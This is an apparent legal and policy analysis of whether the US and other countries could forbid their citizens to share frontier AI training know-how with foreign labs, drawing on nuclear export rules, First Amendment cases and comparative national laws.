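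The draft agreement requires each member government to forbid prohibited research by anyone "within its jurisdiction". It does not specify whether that phrase includes a citizen who has moved to a country outside the agreement. A is such a citizen, so a member government that wanted to stop A would need a clear law of its own.

| Drafting choice | S. 321 | Article VIII |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden work | Almost any AI research or development linked to China | Prohibited research, wherever it happens |
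| Forbidden help | Collaborating, aiding, transferring information | Funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, supplying tools or chips |
| Permission | None | Controlled research may continue under monitoring |
| Published work | No exclusion | No one may publish prohibited research |
| State of mind | The person must act intentionally | Each government decides for its own criminal law |
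| Penalties | Fines, lost benefits, immigration consequences | Each government decides |

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but defend it on the grounds that efficiency can improve suddenly as well as steadily. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need few chips.

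Critics may also fear that governments would use such powers for political repression. The draft's reply is that superintelligence controlled by a few people would concentrate power far more than the controls would. This would persuade only someone who already thinks superintelligence is a real prospect, since anyone who doubts it would be accepting the controls for very little benefit.

A more practical difficulty is that nobody has defined which know-how the rule would cover. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but a researcher with a slightly faster training method has no obvious way to tell whether it is a material step toward such an AI. In his 2026 paper on verification, Scher leaves open which research a halt should restrict and warns that badly designed rules could damage research that remains legal.

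### Proposals in 2026

Congressional bills on AI and China from 2026 mostly concern companies and agencies. Representative Bill Huizenga proposed sanctions on Chinese and Russian entities that copy American models by querying them at scale (Bloomberg, *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms*, 2026). The Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026). One bill in a package of four Senate bills would require yearly assessments of China's AI (IANS, *US senators target China tech loopholes*, 2026). None of these measures would forbid an American to work for a foreign lab.

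The closest thing to a rule on individuals was a letter that lawmakers from both parties, including Senators Ron Wyden and John Cornyn, sent to the Commerce Department in August. They asked it to use the power Congress gave it in 2022 to control help to civilian intelligence agencies. IANS's *US lawmakers seek China intelligence work ban* (2026) quotes their complaint that such agencies "can still legally hire consultants in the United States". If Commerce agreed, an American might need a license to train a model for China's civilian intelligence agencies, but could still join a commercial lab in Beijing.

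### An AI version of Part 810

The rule below is only an illustration, which no government or organization has proposed. It combines the structure of Part 810, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, with the draft agreement's limits on computation. It assumes that the United States belongs to a joint project and that the other members have similar laws.

1. No person subject to US jurisdiction may take part, directly or indirectly, in training a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^24 operations outside the joint project, or in giving an existing model more than 10^23 operations of further training. No license is available for this work.
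2. Taking part includes instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting, paid or unpaid, if the help concerns the design of a training run, its data, its methods, or the software that lets many chips train one model.
3. The same help with a general-purpose model trained on 10^22 to 10^24 operations needs only a report within 30 days, as long as the employer, the worker and the chips are all in approved countries. Otherwise it needs a specific license.
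4. Help with a listed sensitive method needs a specific license in every country, whatever the size of the model. The list starts with training across scattered small clusters and methods that greatly reduce the computation needed.
5. Publications and open courses are exempt. Help tailored to a particular recipient is not exempt, even if it uses only published facts.
6. A person breaks the rule only if they know, or have reason to know, the facts that make the help forbidden.

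#### The forbidden run

Clause 1 copies Part 810's rule that no authorization can cover nuclear explosives. But the nuclear rule can refer to a weapon or a material, while the size of a training run depends on when somebody stops it. An H100 chip working at half its peak speed performs about 5 × 10^14 operations a second. A thousand of them would reach 10^24 operations in about 23 days, and would use up the allowance for further training in a little over two days. An engineer at a lab with a thousand chips can see that the lab could break the limit next month, but may be unable to tell whether it will.

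The rule would also have to add up all the training that goes into one model, or a lab could split a large run into smaller ones that are each permitted.

The limit makes sense only if there is a joint project. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both from 2025, took four to five times the limit. If Congress passed clause 1 today, without an agreement, the clause would forbid Americans to help with many ordinary commercial models.

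#### Which help counts

Part 810 covers work on the reactor vessel but not the switchyard. In AI, the closest equivalent of the vessel is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The draft agreement makes a similar distinction by including model designs, training data and training algorithms in its definition of frontier methods and excluding techniques such as prompting that do not change the parameters. Clause 2 does roughly the same, so an American could still install a lab's cooling system, run its payroll, or build a shopping app on a finished model.

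The word "indirectly" makes the line less clear. Suppose an American maintains a free software library that thousands of companies use to train models. Clause 5 protects the public code. But if a foreign lab reports a fault that appears only on its own large cluster, and the American spends a week fixing it, the American has probably helped with a training run. Most programmers would see this work as routine customer support. A broader clause covering all software the lab uses would catch database engineers and people who write email-sorting tools.

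A narrow clause, by contrast, misses some very valuable people. A research director might never touch a training run and still decide which ideas get the lab's chips. A recruiter might bring in the engineers the lab needs, much as Allen Ho recruited nuclear experts for his Chinese client. Someone who tests finished models might show the lab what to fix in the next run. Clause 2 does not clearly cover any of them. Congress could add management, recruiting and testing, but the rule would then also cover headhunters and product reviewers who know almost nothing about training.

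It also misses ways to improve a model after training. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that developers can make some models more capable by running them longer on each problem. An American could teach a foreign lab to do this without changing the model's parameters.

#### Approved countries and sensitive methods

Clause 3 counts the employer, the worker and the chips separately because of the three-country example in the draft agreement. A lab could avoid a rule based only on the chips by renting them in an approved country, or one based only on the employer by hiring through a subsidiary. The drawback of the strict version is that an American at a British company would need a license whenever the company rented computing power from a data center not on the list.

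Officials could decide on licenses using much the same factors the Department of Energy uses, including whether the lab could get comparable help elsewhere. That factor would often favor approval for ordinary machine-learning engineers, whom a lab can hire in many countries, but would count against it for the few hundred people with experience of the largest training runs.

Part 810 also makes it easier to help with reactor safety, and an AI rule could do the same for safety testing. The draft agreement already allows exceptions for safety evaluations. But a test that shows where a model fails can help the lab make it more capable, so officials would need to see how the lab would use the results.

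Clause 4 exists because a rule based only on the size of a run would miss the research that makes smaller runs possible. According to Scher, many of the innovations in leading models took no more than about 10^21 operations to develop, a tenth of the amount at which the draft agreement starts to require approval. An American could therefore help a foreign lab discover an important method without coming near either threshold.

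A clause about methods that "greatly reduce" computation requires people to predict results, and small experiments are a poor guide to how a method will perform at scale. An American who advised on such an experiment could not have known whether the method would turn out to be sensitive, whereas a nuclear engineer can tell from the outset that a project involves enriching uranium.

People could ask the government in advance whether an activity needs permission, as Part 810 lets anyone do. The Department of Energy normally answers within 30 days, though only a written interpretation from its general counsel binds the department. An AI researcher may try several ideas in 30 days and would have to describe each one to officials, who would need enough skill to judge it and enough security to keep it from leaking.

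#### Published facts

Drafters can exempt help that passes on only public information, as Part 810 does, or control tailored help regardless of its sources, as the ITAR does. They can also forbid people to publish the most dangerous research, as the draft agreement does.

Clause 5 follows the ITAR. A full exemption for basic research, as in the nuclear rules, would leave a large gap because basic results in AI become products so quickly. Gupta and Reddie observe that well-funded labs put fundamental research into use within days. They use this to argue against controlling applied AI, since controls would also kill basic research, but the same speed means that an exemption for basic research would let through much of what a rival lab wants. A ban on publishing would close the gap but would conflict much more seriously with freedom of speech.

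#### What the person must know

S. 321 punishes only people who act "intentionally", which works for a ban on research in China because people usually know when they are working with a Chinese organization. That requirement would work badly for clause 1, because a lab could withhold the total size of a run from its American staff, who could then truthfully say they never intended to help with a forbidden one.

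The "reason to know" standard, which Part 810 uses for nuclear explosives, makes it harder to benefit from such ignorance. A prosecutor or regulator could point to the number of chips, the budget, or a manager who refused to answer. The draft agreement goes further and presumes that unauthorized AI development beyond its training limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a government could not excuse the work by denying that aim. That presumption suits a dispute between states, but if applied to individuals, it would punish a junior engineer who honestly believed the lab had permission.

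Even the "reason to know" standard favors a covert program that divides its work. If each of twenty advisers sees one small part, perhaps none has reason to know what the parts add up to.

### The four people under this rule

Suppose a commercial lab in a country outside the agreement is planning a run of 10^25 operations.

A, the US citizen who moves there to take a job, breaks clause 1 by continuing to help with the plan after learning of it. If the lab has hidden the plan from A, clause 3 is more useful to the government. Under clause 3, A needs a license to help with any general-purpose model above 10^22 operations, because the country is not approved. Sixteen H100s can perform that many operations in about two weeks, so almost any serious lab trains models that large, and A could hardly claim not to know that the lab does.

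B, who advises the lab by video from a third country, is in the same position. One call about which data to use could be enough to require a license, even if B sends no files and accepts no money. Under the strict test in clause 3, living in an approved country would not exempt B.

C may publish the paper but may not spend a month adapting the method to the lab's machines, even if every piece of advice comes from the paper. C could, however, answer the lab's questions on a public forum, where clause 5 would probably protect the replies. The lab would have to reveal its problems publicly, which an open commercial lab might accept but a secret one probably wouldn't.

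The rule covers D, the foreign national, while D works in California, because D is then under US jurisdiction. It stops applying when D goes home. If D's country has joined the agreement, that country's own law should then cover D. If it has not, D can join the lab and teach it everything the rule forbids A to teach.

S. 321 would treat some of them differently if the lab were in China. A and B could not work for it, even on a small medical model. C's private replies would be unlawful transfers of information if they concerned AI research, and the paper's legal status would be uncertain. The bill would generally not cover D, even while D was working in California on a temporary visa.

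### How fast the rule would go out of date

Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the high rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need about 1.7 × 10^22 after one year, which is close to the bottom of the range in clause 3. Within a few more months, help with such a model would need no license or report unless it involved a sensitive method. At the low rate, the drop to 1.7 × 10^22 would take nearly four years. A restriction on research is supposed to slow this decline, but it would have to work in countries outside the agreement too.

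The list of sensitive methods could go out of date even faster. OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024. Less than five months later, as Gupta and Reddie recount, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that worked in a similar way. If an official had put this technique on the list that autumn, much of it would have been public within a few months.

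The draft agreement lets the head of its technical body immediately change the thresholds and the boundaries of restricted research in urgent cases. The change expires after 30 days unless the agreement's governing council, initially the United States and China, approves it. An American rule could include a similar emergency power. But people would need to see the list of restricted methods to comply with it, and publishing that list would reveal to rival labs which new methods are most valuable.

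One way around this is to list what is allowed. Above 10^22 operations, the draft agreement permits only techniques that the technical body has approved, so a new method stays forbidden until someone reviews it. The Department of Energy switched its list of countries to this approach in 2015. Under a similar assistance rule, Americans could freely help foreign labs use approved methods but would need a license for anything newer. Officials could control a secret discovery without describing it. But machine-learning engineers modify their methods constantly, so a small foreign company with an American adviser might need a license every time it tried an unlisted method.

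## Can a government forbid people to share unclassified knowledge?

Under the illustrative rule above, an American could break the law by telling a foreign engineer something true, useful and unclassified. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge "the freedom of speech", and teaching and advice are speech. But the law also punishes words that help someone commit a crime, such as a bank clerk telling a robber how to open the vault. Since the 1970s, American courts have been working out which principle governs technical help to foreigners.

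Much depends on how a court classifies the law. A law that applies because of what someone communicates is content-based and usually has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the government must show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than that interest requires. A law that affects speech only as a side effect of regulating something else faces intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people before they speak. An example is a requirement to get a license before publishing.

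### Advice under a contract

United States v. Edler Industries began when an American aerospace firm agreed to help a French company with a manufacturing technique called tape wrapping. The State Department refused the export licenses, and the firm did the work anyway. Judge Ely, writing for the appeals court, records a $25,000 fine for the company. Vernon Edler received a suspended two-year sentence on condition that he serve ten weekends in a jail-type institution.

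In 1978 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ordered a new trial because the trial court had read the arms rules too broadly. The appeals court held that the rules covered only technical data "significantly and directly related" to specific items on the Munitions List. If the information also had peaceful uses, the rules applied only if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended a military use. Read this way, the rules controlled the conduct of assisting foreign companies with arms and did not interfere with protected speech.

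The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981), a legal opinion for the State Department, built on Edler. It concluded that the government may require a license from an American who agrees to help a foreign enterprise develop sensitive technology, because the advice is part of a joint undertaking. It also concluded that the government generally may not require a license from a university lecturer who has no tie to any foreign enterprise and merely has reason to believe that a listener will take the information abroad. A and B resemble the American in the first case because they work for a foreign lab. C's published paper resembles the lecture, but the longer C keeps sending private replies, the more C's position resembles that of A and B.

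The department saw a problem with its own argument. The bank clerk helps with a crime, but the French company was not breaking US law, nor are most foreign AI labs. The department answered that the government can still stop Americans from taking part because the government has a compelling interest in suppressing sensitive technologies abroad. It also suggested that Edler might be too generous to exporters, since a foreign company that has gained a capability can later change its mind about how to use it. That reasoning applies well to general-purpose AI, but the department offered it only as "a respectable argument".

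Public availability is a weak defense for someone who works with a foreign recipient. A later Ninth Circuit opinion, quoted in *First amendment and ITARs* (1993), rejected a man's claim that anyone could have used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the data he sent abroad.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and said he had worked from public sources and interviews. But the Atomic Energy Act treats weapon designs as "born secret", so the restriction applies even to someone who works out a design without seeing a government document. The government argued that combining facts from the public domain could threaten immediate and irreparable harm.

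A federal judge agreed and issued a preliminary order barring publication. No higher court ruled on it. About six months later a newspaper printed similar information from another amateur. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article.

The case gives little support to a ban on publishing AI methods. The judge relied on a statute Congress wrote for nuclear secrets, and no equivalent exists for AI. He was also considering a description of a known weapon, whereas a training method becomes dangerous only if other people build on it with a great deal of computing power. And the ban delayed the information by only a few months because a second person could work it out, which would happen often in a field as crowded as machine learning.

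### Encryption as a munition

Until the end of 1996, the Munitions List included most strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a license to export it. Because disclosing technical data to a foreigner counted as an export even inside the United States, Bernstein said he could not safely teach his own algorithm, present it at a conference or post it online.

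In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. A Ninth Circuit panel reached a similar result in 1999 under the Commerce Department's version of the rules, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants could not promptly get a judge to review a refusal. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never produced a decision.

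Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export them in a printed textbook but required a license to export them electronically. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said that code performs tasks, so a strong enough national-security interest could justify controls, and it sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new rules. Bernstein and Junger established that code can be speech, but neither case produced a final appellate ruling that export controls on it are unconstitutional.

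The 1996 encryption rules also required Americans to get a license before intentionally helping foreigners develop strong encryption abroad, but teaching or discussing cryptography did not by itself prove intent. The Justice Department had drawn roughly the same line in 1981.

The digital-rights group EFF, which backed Bernstein's challenge, argued in June 2026 that export controls on language models raise the same concerns. An article in Lawfare disputes that people have any general right to share model weights. Weights are harder to defend as speech than Snuffle because no person writes or reads them. Know-how is easier to defend, since a researcher who explains a training method in English is plainly speaking.

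### Expert advice to terrorist groups

The Supreme Court's most important ruling on assistance is Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010). Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a foreign group that the Secretary of State has designated as terrorist. Support includes training, expert advice, services and personnel. Two citizens and six organizations wanted to help two designated groups with their peaceful activities, for example by teaching members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) to use international law to settle disputes.

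The Court upheld the ban by six votes to three. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* explains that Chief Justice Roberts rejected the government's claim that the law regulated mainly conduct, because it restricted these plaintiffs' speech based on its content. But he deferred to Congress's judgment that even peaceful help frees a group's resources for violence and makes the group look legitimate.

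Several features of the law helped it survive:

- It covered work done for a designated group or in coordination with one, and the group could challenge its designation in court.
- The supporter had to know that the group was on the list or engaged in terrorism, though not intend to further the violence.
- Anyone could still praise the PKK, write about it or argue its case independently.

Roberts wrote that the Court was not approving limits on independent speech or an extension of the ban to domestic groups. Justice Breyer dissented, arguing that the law punished people for communicating political ideas and lawful ways of pursuing them. Cole (2013), who represented the challengers, calls the decision a dramatic retreat from the principles that protect speech and association. Margulies (2011), in *Advising Terrorism*, reads it as a decision to curb such groups' "human capital", which is also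 the purpose of a rule on know-how.

### Services to the International Criminal Court

Two rulings from July 2025 show how much *Holder* depends on who receives the help. President Trump had imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which was investigating Israeli officials. His order forbade Americans to provide services for the prosecutor's benefit, on penalty of up to twenty years in prison. The law professors Gabor Rona and Lisa Davis stopped advising and training the prosecutor's staff, and Rona also dropped plans for blog posts about the court. In *Rona v. Trump* (2025), Judge Jesse Furman held that the ban restricted speech based on its content, failed strict scrutiny, and could not lawfully apply to the two professors.

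In *Smith v. Trump* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine found the same ban likely to fail even intermediate scrutiny. The government said it was protecting American and allied personnel from prosecution. But the two plaintiffs were helping with cases about Myanmar, Bangladesh and Afghanistan, and the government did not explain how that help threatened its interest. The court noted that the order could have prohibited only services related to the investigations that worried the government.

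These are trial-court decisions with narrow effects. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law notes that the Maine injunction protects only two people's speech-based services. The case was ongoing in June 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Smith v. Trump*.

### A ban on working for a named AI lab

Suppose Congress let officials designate foreign AI labs and forbade Americans to work on frontier training for those labs. This law would look much like the Holder ban in form. The lab is named, the employee knows who the employer is, and A can still publish papers or argue publicly that the lab deserves support. A's job also involves more than talking, such as writing code for the lab's machines and starting and stopping training runs. The government could say it regulates the job and any effect on A's speech is incidental.

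That last argument is weaker for B, whose help consists entirely of advice. In its brief in the Maine case, the ACLU (2025) relied on a test from Holder, under which a law restricts speech directly when "communicating a message" triggers it. Advice over a video call meets that test. In March 2026, the Supreme Court also made it harder to treat expert advice as mere professional conduct. In Chiles v. Salazar, a Colorado counselor challenged a state ban on therapy meant to change a child's sexual orientation or gender identity. The lower courts had upheld the ban as a rule about professional conduct, according to the Syracuse Law Review's *The First Amendment in Therapy*, but the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that it regulated her speech and told them to apply strict scrutiny. But the justices stressed that Colorado had censored one viewpoint, and an AI rule would apply to B regardless of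 B's opinions.

A challenger's best argument is that the link between the help and the harm is weak. Congress found that terrorist groups are so tainted by crime that any contribution assists it, but a commercial lab that makes coding tools is not tainted in that way. After the ICC rulings, a judge would probably ask why an American may not help the lab's medical-imaging team. The challenger could add that the lab can get similar advice from Canadians or published papers, so the ban silences Americans without protecting anyone.

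The government's case would be strongest under a narrow law with a good factual record. If the ban covered only frontier training, Congress had found that such training was dangerous wherever it took place, and other countries had agreed to stop it, judges would have strong reasons to defer, as they did in Holder. Such a ban would probably survive for A and would have a fair chance for B. A ban on all services to any lab in a rival country, with no finding about particular labs, would be much more vulnerable, and S. 321 is about that broad.

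The lawsuits over AI export controls have hardly touched these questions. Legion LegalTech came closest in its suit over the June 2026 order, arguing, as Harvard Law Review notes, that Fable and its answers are among the "informational materials" that the sanctions statute protects. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that a model's answers are themselves protected speech. One of the first judges to consider the matter doubted that they are. Neither argument settles whether Americans may advise a foreign lab.

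### A ban on publishing methods

A ban on publishing has almost none of the features that led the Court to uphold the law in Holder. C's paper is addressed to everyone, C has coordinated with nobody, and the ban would leave C no independent way to say the same thing. Under the 1981 opinion, a license requirement for the paper would be presumptively unconstitutional, except in special circumstances such as a grave and immediate threat to national security. Even an official who was sure that a method would help a hostile lab could seldom show that the harm was immediate.

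Congress could try punishing authors after they publish instead of requiring a license before. That would avoid the rule against prior restraints, but the law would still be content-based, and the government would have to show that nothing narrower would work. Its strongest case would involve a specific, secret discovery that let a small cluster train a very dangerous model. A general ban on papers about training efficiency would cover thousands of harmless ones.

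A treaty would not remove the problem, because the Supreme Court has long held that the Constitution limits what treaties can authorize. If the United States joined the draft agreement to halt frontier AI, American courts might uphold its limits on training but refuse to enforce its ban on publishing prohibited research.

### Terms a researcher could not apply

The Constitution also requires a criminal law to be clear enough that ordinary people can tell what it forbids. In the Holder litigation, the Ninth Circuit found "training", "service" and part of "expert advice or assistance" too vague. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the statute defined its terms and plainly covered what these plaintiffs wanted to do. But the definitions left odd boundaries. Training meant teaching a "specific skill" rather than general knowledge, and government lawyers counted a lesson on the "political geography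 of terrorist organizations" as teaching a specific skill.

An AI rule could easily be less clear than that. Clause 4 of the illustrative rule, for example, uses the phrase "greatly reduce". If an American suggests a way of filtering data that saves 20 percent of the computation in a small experiment, that hardly seems great. But if the lab combines it with three other methods that each save 20 percent, the total computation falls by 59 percent. Neither the American nor a prosecutor could say with confidence whether the advice was legal.

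Drafters could reduce the problem by naming particular methods, setting a numerical threshold with a standard test, or punishing only people who knew that a method met the definition. Each option would fail to cover some of the help the government wants to stop. Courts would also apply a more lenient vagueness test to a purely civil penalty, though they are stricter when a law affects speech.

### Why agencies leave research alone

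Export agencies avoid most of these disputes by exempting published information and fundamental research. The policy goes back to 1985, when President Reagan directed the government to use classification if it needed to restrict federally funded basic research. Harvard Law Review describes the EAR's exclusion for published material as a way of writing First Amendment values into the regulations. The exclusions also help the government in court, because a judge is more likely to accept limits on private assistance when scientists remain free to publish.

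These exclusions protect university researchers better than they protect the people who know most about frontier AI. Leading labs keep many of their best methods secret, so an engineer who leaves a lab and explains those methods to a foreign employer cannot rely on the exclusions.

### The right to work, and other countries

A could also argue that a ban would take away a job as well as a chance to speak. American courts recognize some liberty to choose an occupation, but they usually uphold restrictions that have a rational purpose, so this argument would rarely succeed alone. The argument is stronger when a ban depends on a person's associations. In United States v. Robel (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred members of a Communist organization from all jobs in defense plants, even jobs that were not sensitive. An AI rule that depends on what A does for the lab would mostly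 avoid that objection.

The government can place more restrictions on people who have agreed to them. In Snepp v. United States (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up the profits from a book because he had broken a promise to let the agency review it before publication, even though the government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information. A joint project could ask its researchers for a similar promise.

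Many other democracies protect speech less absolutely than the United States does. The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments restrict expression for national security if the restriction has a clear legal basis and is necessary in a democratic society. A British or French court could therefore weigh a publication ban against the danger of the research, whereas an American court would start by presuming the ban invalid. Judges in China cannot strike down a national law on free-speech grounds. If all these countries joined the same project, a paper that a researcher could not legally publish in Paris or Beijing might still be legal to publish in Boston.

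## Which countries bind their own citizens, and who is left out?

Congress could pass a law covering an American who moves to a foreign AI lab and one who advises it by video. The law could not stop the lab from hiring a German, a South Korean or an Indian instead. Whether they may take the jobs depends on their own governments.

### Residence or citizenship

Article 8 of the European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation sets a common rule on technical assistance. The text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616* defines assistance about as broadly as Part 810 does, including advice, training and "transmission of working knowledge or skills". But the rule applies only when the assistance relates to an item on the EU's control list and the item is or may be intended for one of these uses: chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, missiles that can carry them, certain military uses in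 countries under an arms embargo, or parts for illegally exported military goods.

Someone who knows of such a use must tell the authorities, who decide whether the help needs authorization. If the authorities tell the person about the use first, the help automatically needs authorization. Someone who only suspects such a use has no duty unless a member state has added one. The rule also exempts public information, basic scientific research, and help to a short list of partner countries that includes the United States and Japan.

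Article 8 differs from the American rules mainly in whom it binds. It covers people who give help from inside the EU and EU residents who give help elsewhere, whatever their citizenship. It therefore covers a Chinese engineer who lives in Munich and spends a month advising a missile factory in a third country, but not a German who has settled in that country. A European version of A would escape the rule by moving there.

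Germany closes part of this gap. Section 49 of its foreign trade ordinance requires a permit for some help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it binds German citizens abroad as well as residents. German Customs' *Restrictions on the movement of services (technical assistance)* treats technical help the same whether it is given in writing, by telephone or in person. In 2017 the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, examined whether Germany could also restrict its citizens' work on conventional arms abroad. It had to consider the EU's free movement guarantees for workers, which could protect a German engineer who takes a job at a French arms company. A national rule on AI know-how would raise the same issue for jobs elsewhere in the EU.

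These rules do not stop a European from helping a civilian AI lab. An engineer living in Paris can train a coding assistant for a company in Shenzhen because Article 8 does not restrict that use.

### Pilots who trained China's forces

Britain has long controlled technical assistance with weapons of mass destruction, including assistance by its nationals abroad. It had no similar control on sharing military skills in October 2022, when the Ministry of Defence warned that up to 30 former military pilots had gone to train China's armed forces, some for about £240,000 a year. The ministry said the recruitment broke no British law.

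The National Security Act 2023 made such work riskier. It punishes people who disclose protected information for a foreign power's benefit, and the government told former pilots that tactics they learned in service could count as protected information. Another offense covers trade secrets, which might include an AI lab's unpublished training methods. Both offenses depend on what information the person passes on, so a pilot who taught only ordinary flying, or an engineer who used only general skills, could argue that they had disclosed nothing protected.

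Australia regulates the work itself through two laws passed in 2024. The Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets Act requires former defense staff to get permission before working for most foreign militaries and governments. Other citizens and permanent residents need permission to train those governments in military tactics or in the use of listed military goods. Working or training without permission can bring up to 20 years in prison. The second law requires Australians to get a permit before providing foreigners abroad with many services connected with listed military goods. Both laws exempt work for close allies.

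An Australian would probably need permission under the first law to teach the Chinese army how to plan air strikes with an AI model, but would not need it under either law to train general models for a commercial lab in Beijing.

Japan and South Korea rely more on other methods. Japan licenses transfers of listed technology, and its exchange-control rules generally treat a Japanese citizen who moves abroad for two years or more as a non-resident. South Korea lets companies in industries such as chips and batteries sign contracts with designated specialists that limit the specialists' ability to move to foreign competitors. These contracts can restrict employment directly, but only for people who sign them.

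| Rule | Who is bound | Which help | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 744.6 | Citizens, permanent residents, protected individuals, US companies, anyone in the country | Support for weapons programs, military intelligence and some chip plants | Anywhere, for citizens and permanent residents |
| EU, Article 8 | Residents, and anyone helping from inside the EU | Help with listed items for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Outside the EU, or to visitors from outside |
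| Germany, section 49 | Citizens and residents | Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Outside the EU |
| Australia, 2024 military-secrets law | Former defense staff; other citizens and permanent residents | Work for foreign militaries and governments; military training | Anywhere, with exemptions for allies |
| China, Announcement 62 (suspended) | Citizens and Chinese organizations | Any substantial help with rare-earth production | Outside China |

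### China's rule on rare earths

The last rule in the table is the broadest, and it covers a civilian industry. Rare earths are a group of metals used in strong magnets for electric motors, wind turbines and weapons, and China dominates their processing. On October 9, 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce issued *商务部公告2025第62号* (2025), known in English as Announcement 62. It required Chinese citizens and organizations to get a license before giving "any substantial assistance or support" (ChemRadar's translation) to rare-earth production abroad. The rule applied to mining, separating and smelting the metals, making magnets, and recycling.

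The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *China expands export control on rare earth minerals and more*, compares China's ban to Commerce's rules on U.S. persons. The ban was broader in some respects, since it applied to every foreign country and did not require the person to know of any military use. The Chinese announcement also contained no exemption like the one Commerce eventually gave Americans who work for companies from partner countries.

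Announcement 62 also controlled listed rare-earth technology, and counted teaching, consulting, joint research and employment as ways of exporting it. According to Chambers, a legal publisher, China's general rules already treated a citizen's provision of a controlled item to a foreigner as an export. The separate ban on assistance meant officials did not have to show that anyone had transferred listed technology.

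The announcement exempted technology in the public domain and basic scientific research. But anyone without a license who published controlled technology that was not yet public could be punished.

An analyst quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements* said the purpose was to stop China's know-how from leaking. The article gives the example of MP Materials, an American producer that developed its California mine in 2017 with help from the Chinese company Shenghe Resources. Under Announcement 62, Shenghe would have needed a license to give that help.

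The ministry suspended the announcement on November 7, 2025, after less than a month, as part of a trade truce with the United States. The suspension was due to end on November 10, 2026, but on November 9 China extended its pause on the October 2025 controls until January 10, 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists Announcement 62 among the six notices covered. The ban on assistance is therefore still suspended in early December 2026, and it was in force too briefly to show whether Chinese engineers would obey it.

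The rule shows that China is willing to regulate its citizens' skills and can do so quickly. The ministry could write a similar rule for frontier AI. Even without an international agreement, China has a commercial reason to keep its researchers' know-how at home, and it has reportedly told some leading AI researchers and executives to avoid traveling to the United States. But a rule that serves as a bargaining chip can be withdrawn in the next trade deal, so a joint project would need a promise that is harder to withdraw.

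### The chemical weapons model

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, contains such a promise. Under Article I, a member state may never help anyone, in any way, to do what the treaty forbids. Article VII requires each state to apply the same prohibitions to people in its territory and back them with criminal law. It must also extend that law to acts "undertaken anywhere" by its nationals.

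Brazil has promised to treat it as a crime if a Brazilian chemist helps make nerve gas in a country that never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, even if the host government paid for the work. If every state had such a law, an employer could not get around one country's ban by hiring another country's citizens.

The draft agreement to halt frontier AI contains no clear duty of this kind. It could adopt the nationality clause almost word for word, but prohibited AI research would still be harder to recognize than nerve gas.

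Many states have been slow to keep the promise. The United States and Britain made it a crime for their nationals to work on chemical weapons abroad. But according to reports from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, only around 120 of the 193 members had laws in the early 2020s covering all the measures it considers basic. Around 40 more had partial laws, and the rest had reported none, a quarter of a century after the treaty took effect. Most of the states that fall short have little chemical industry, so the harm may be limited. A similar gap could matter more for AI, because a researcher in a country with no AI industry can work on a rented data center.

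The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004 to close such gaps without waiting for each state to join a treaty. The resolution requires every UN member to forbid "non-State actors" to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to forbid anyone to assist or finance such efforts, and to maintain export controls. The Council can impose duties like these on countries that never agreed to them, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the resolution.

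However, the resolution defines a non-state actor as someone not acting under the lawful authority of any state. It was written with terrorists and smugglers in mind. A foreign engineer who works openly for a government's weapons program may fall outside the definition, and the resolution does not require states to prosecute their nationals for what they do abroad. A similar resolution on AI could require every country to stop private labs from training forbidden models, but it would do little about A if A's employer were a government. States would need something like Article VII to cover that case.

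### How many researchers each rule would reach

No public register records the citizenship of frontier AI researchers. The nearest substitute is the country where they earned their first degree. MacroPolo, a research group then at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied researchers whose papers NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2022, and treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field. It found that 47 percent had first degrees from China, 18 percent from the United States, 12 percent from Europe, 5 percent from India and 18 percent from elsewhere.

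By the time of the study, 42 percent of the leading researchers worked in the United States. Of that group, 38 percent had first degrees from China, 37 percent from the United States, and about 25 percent from other countries.

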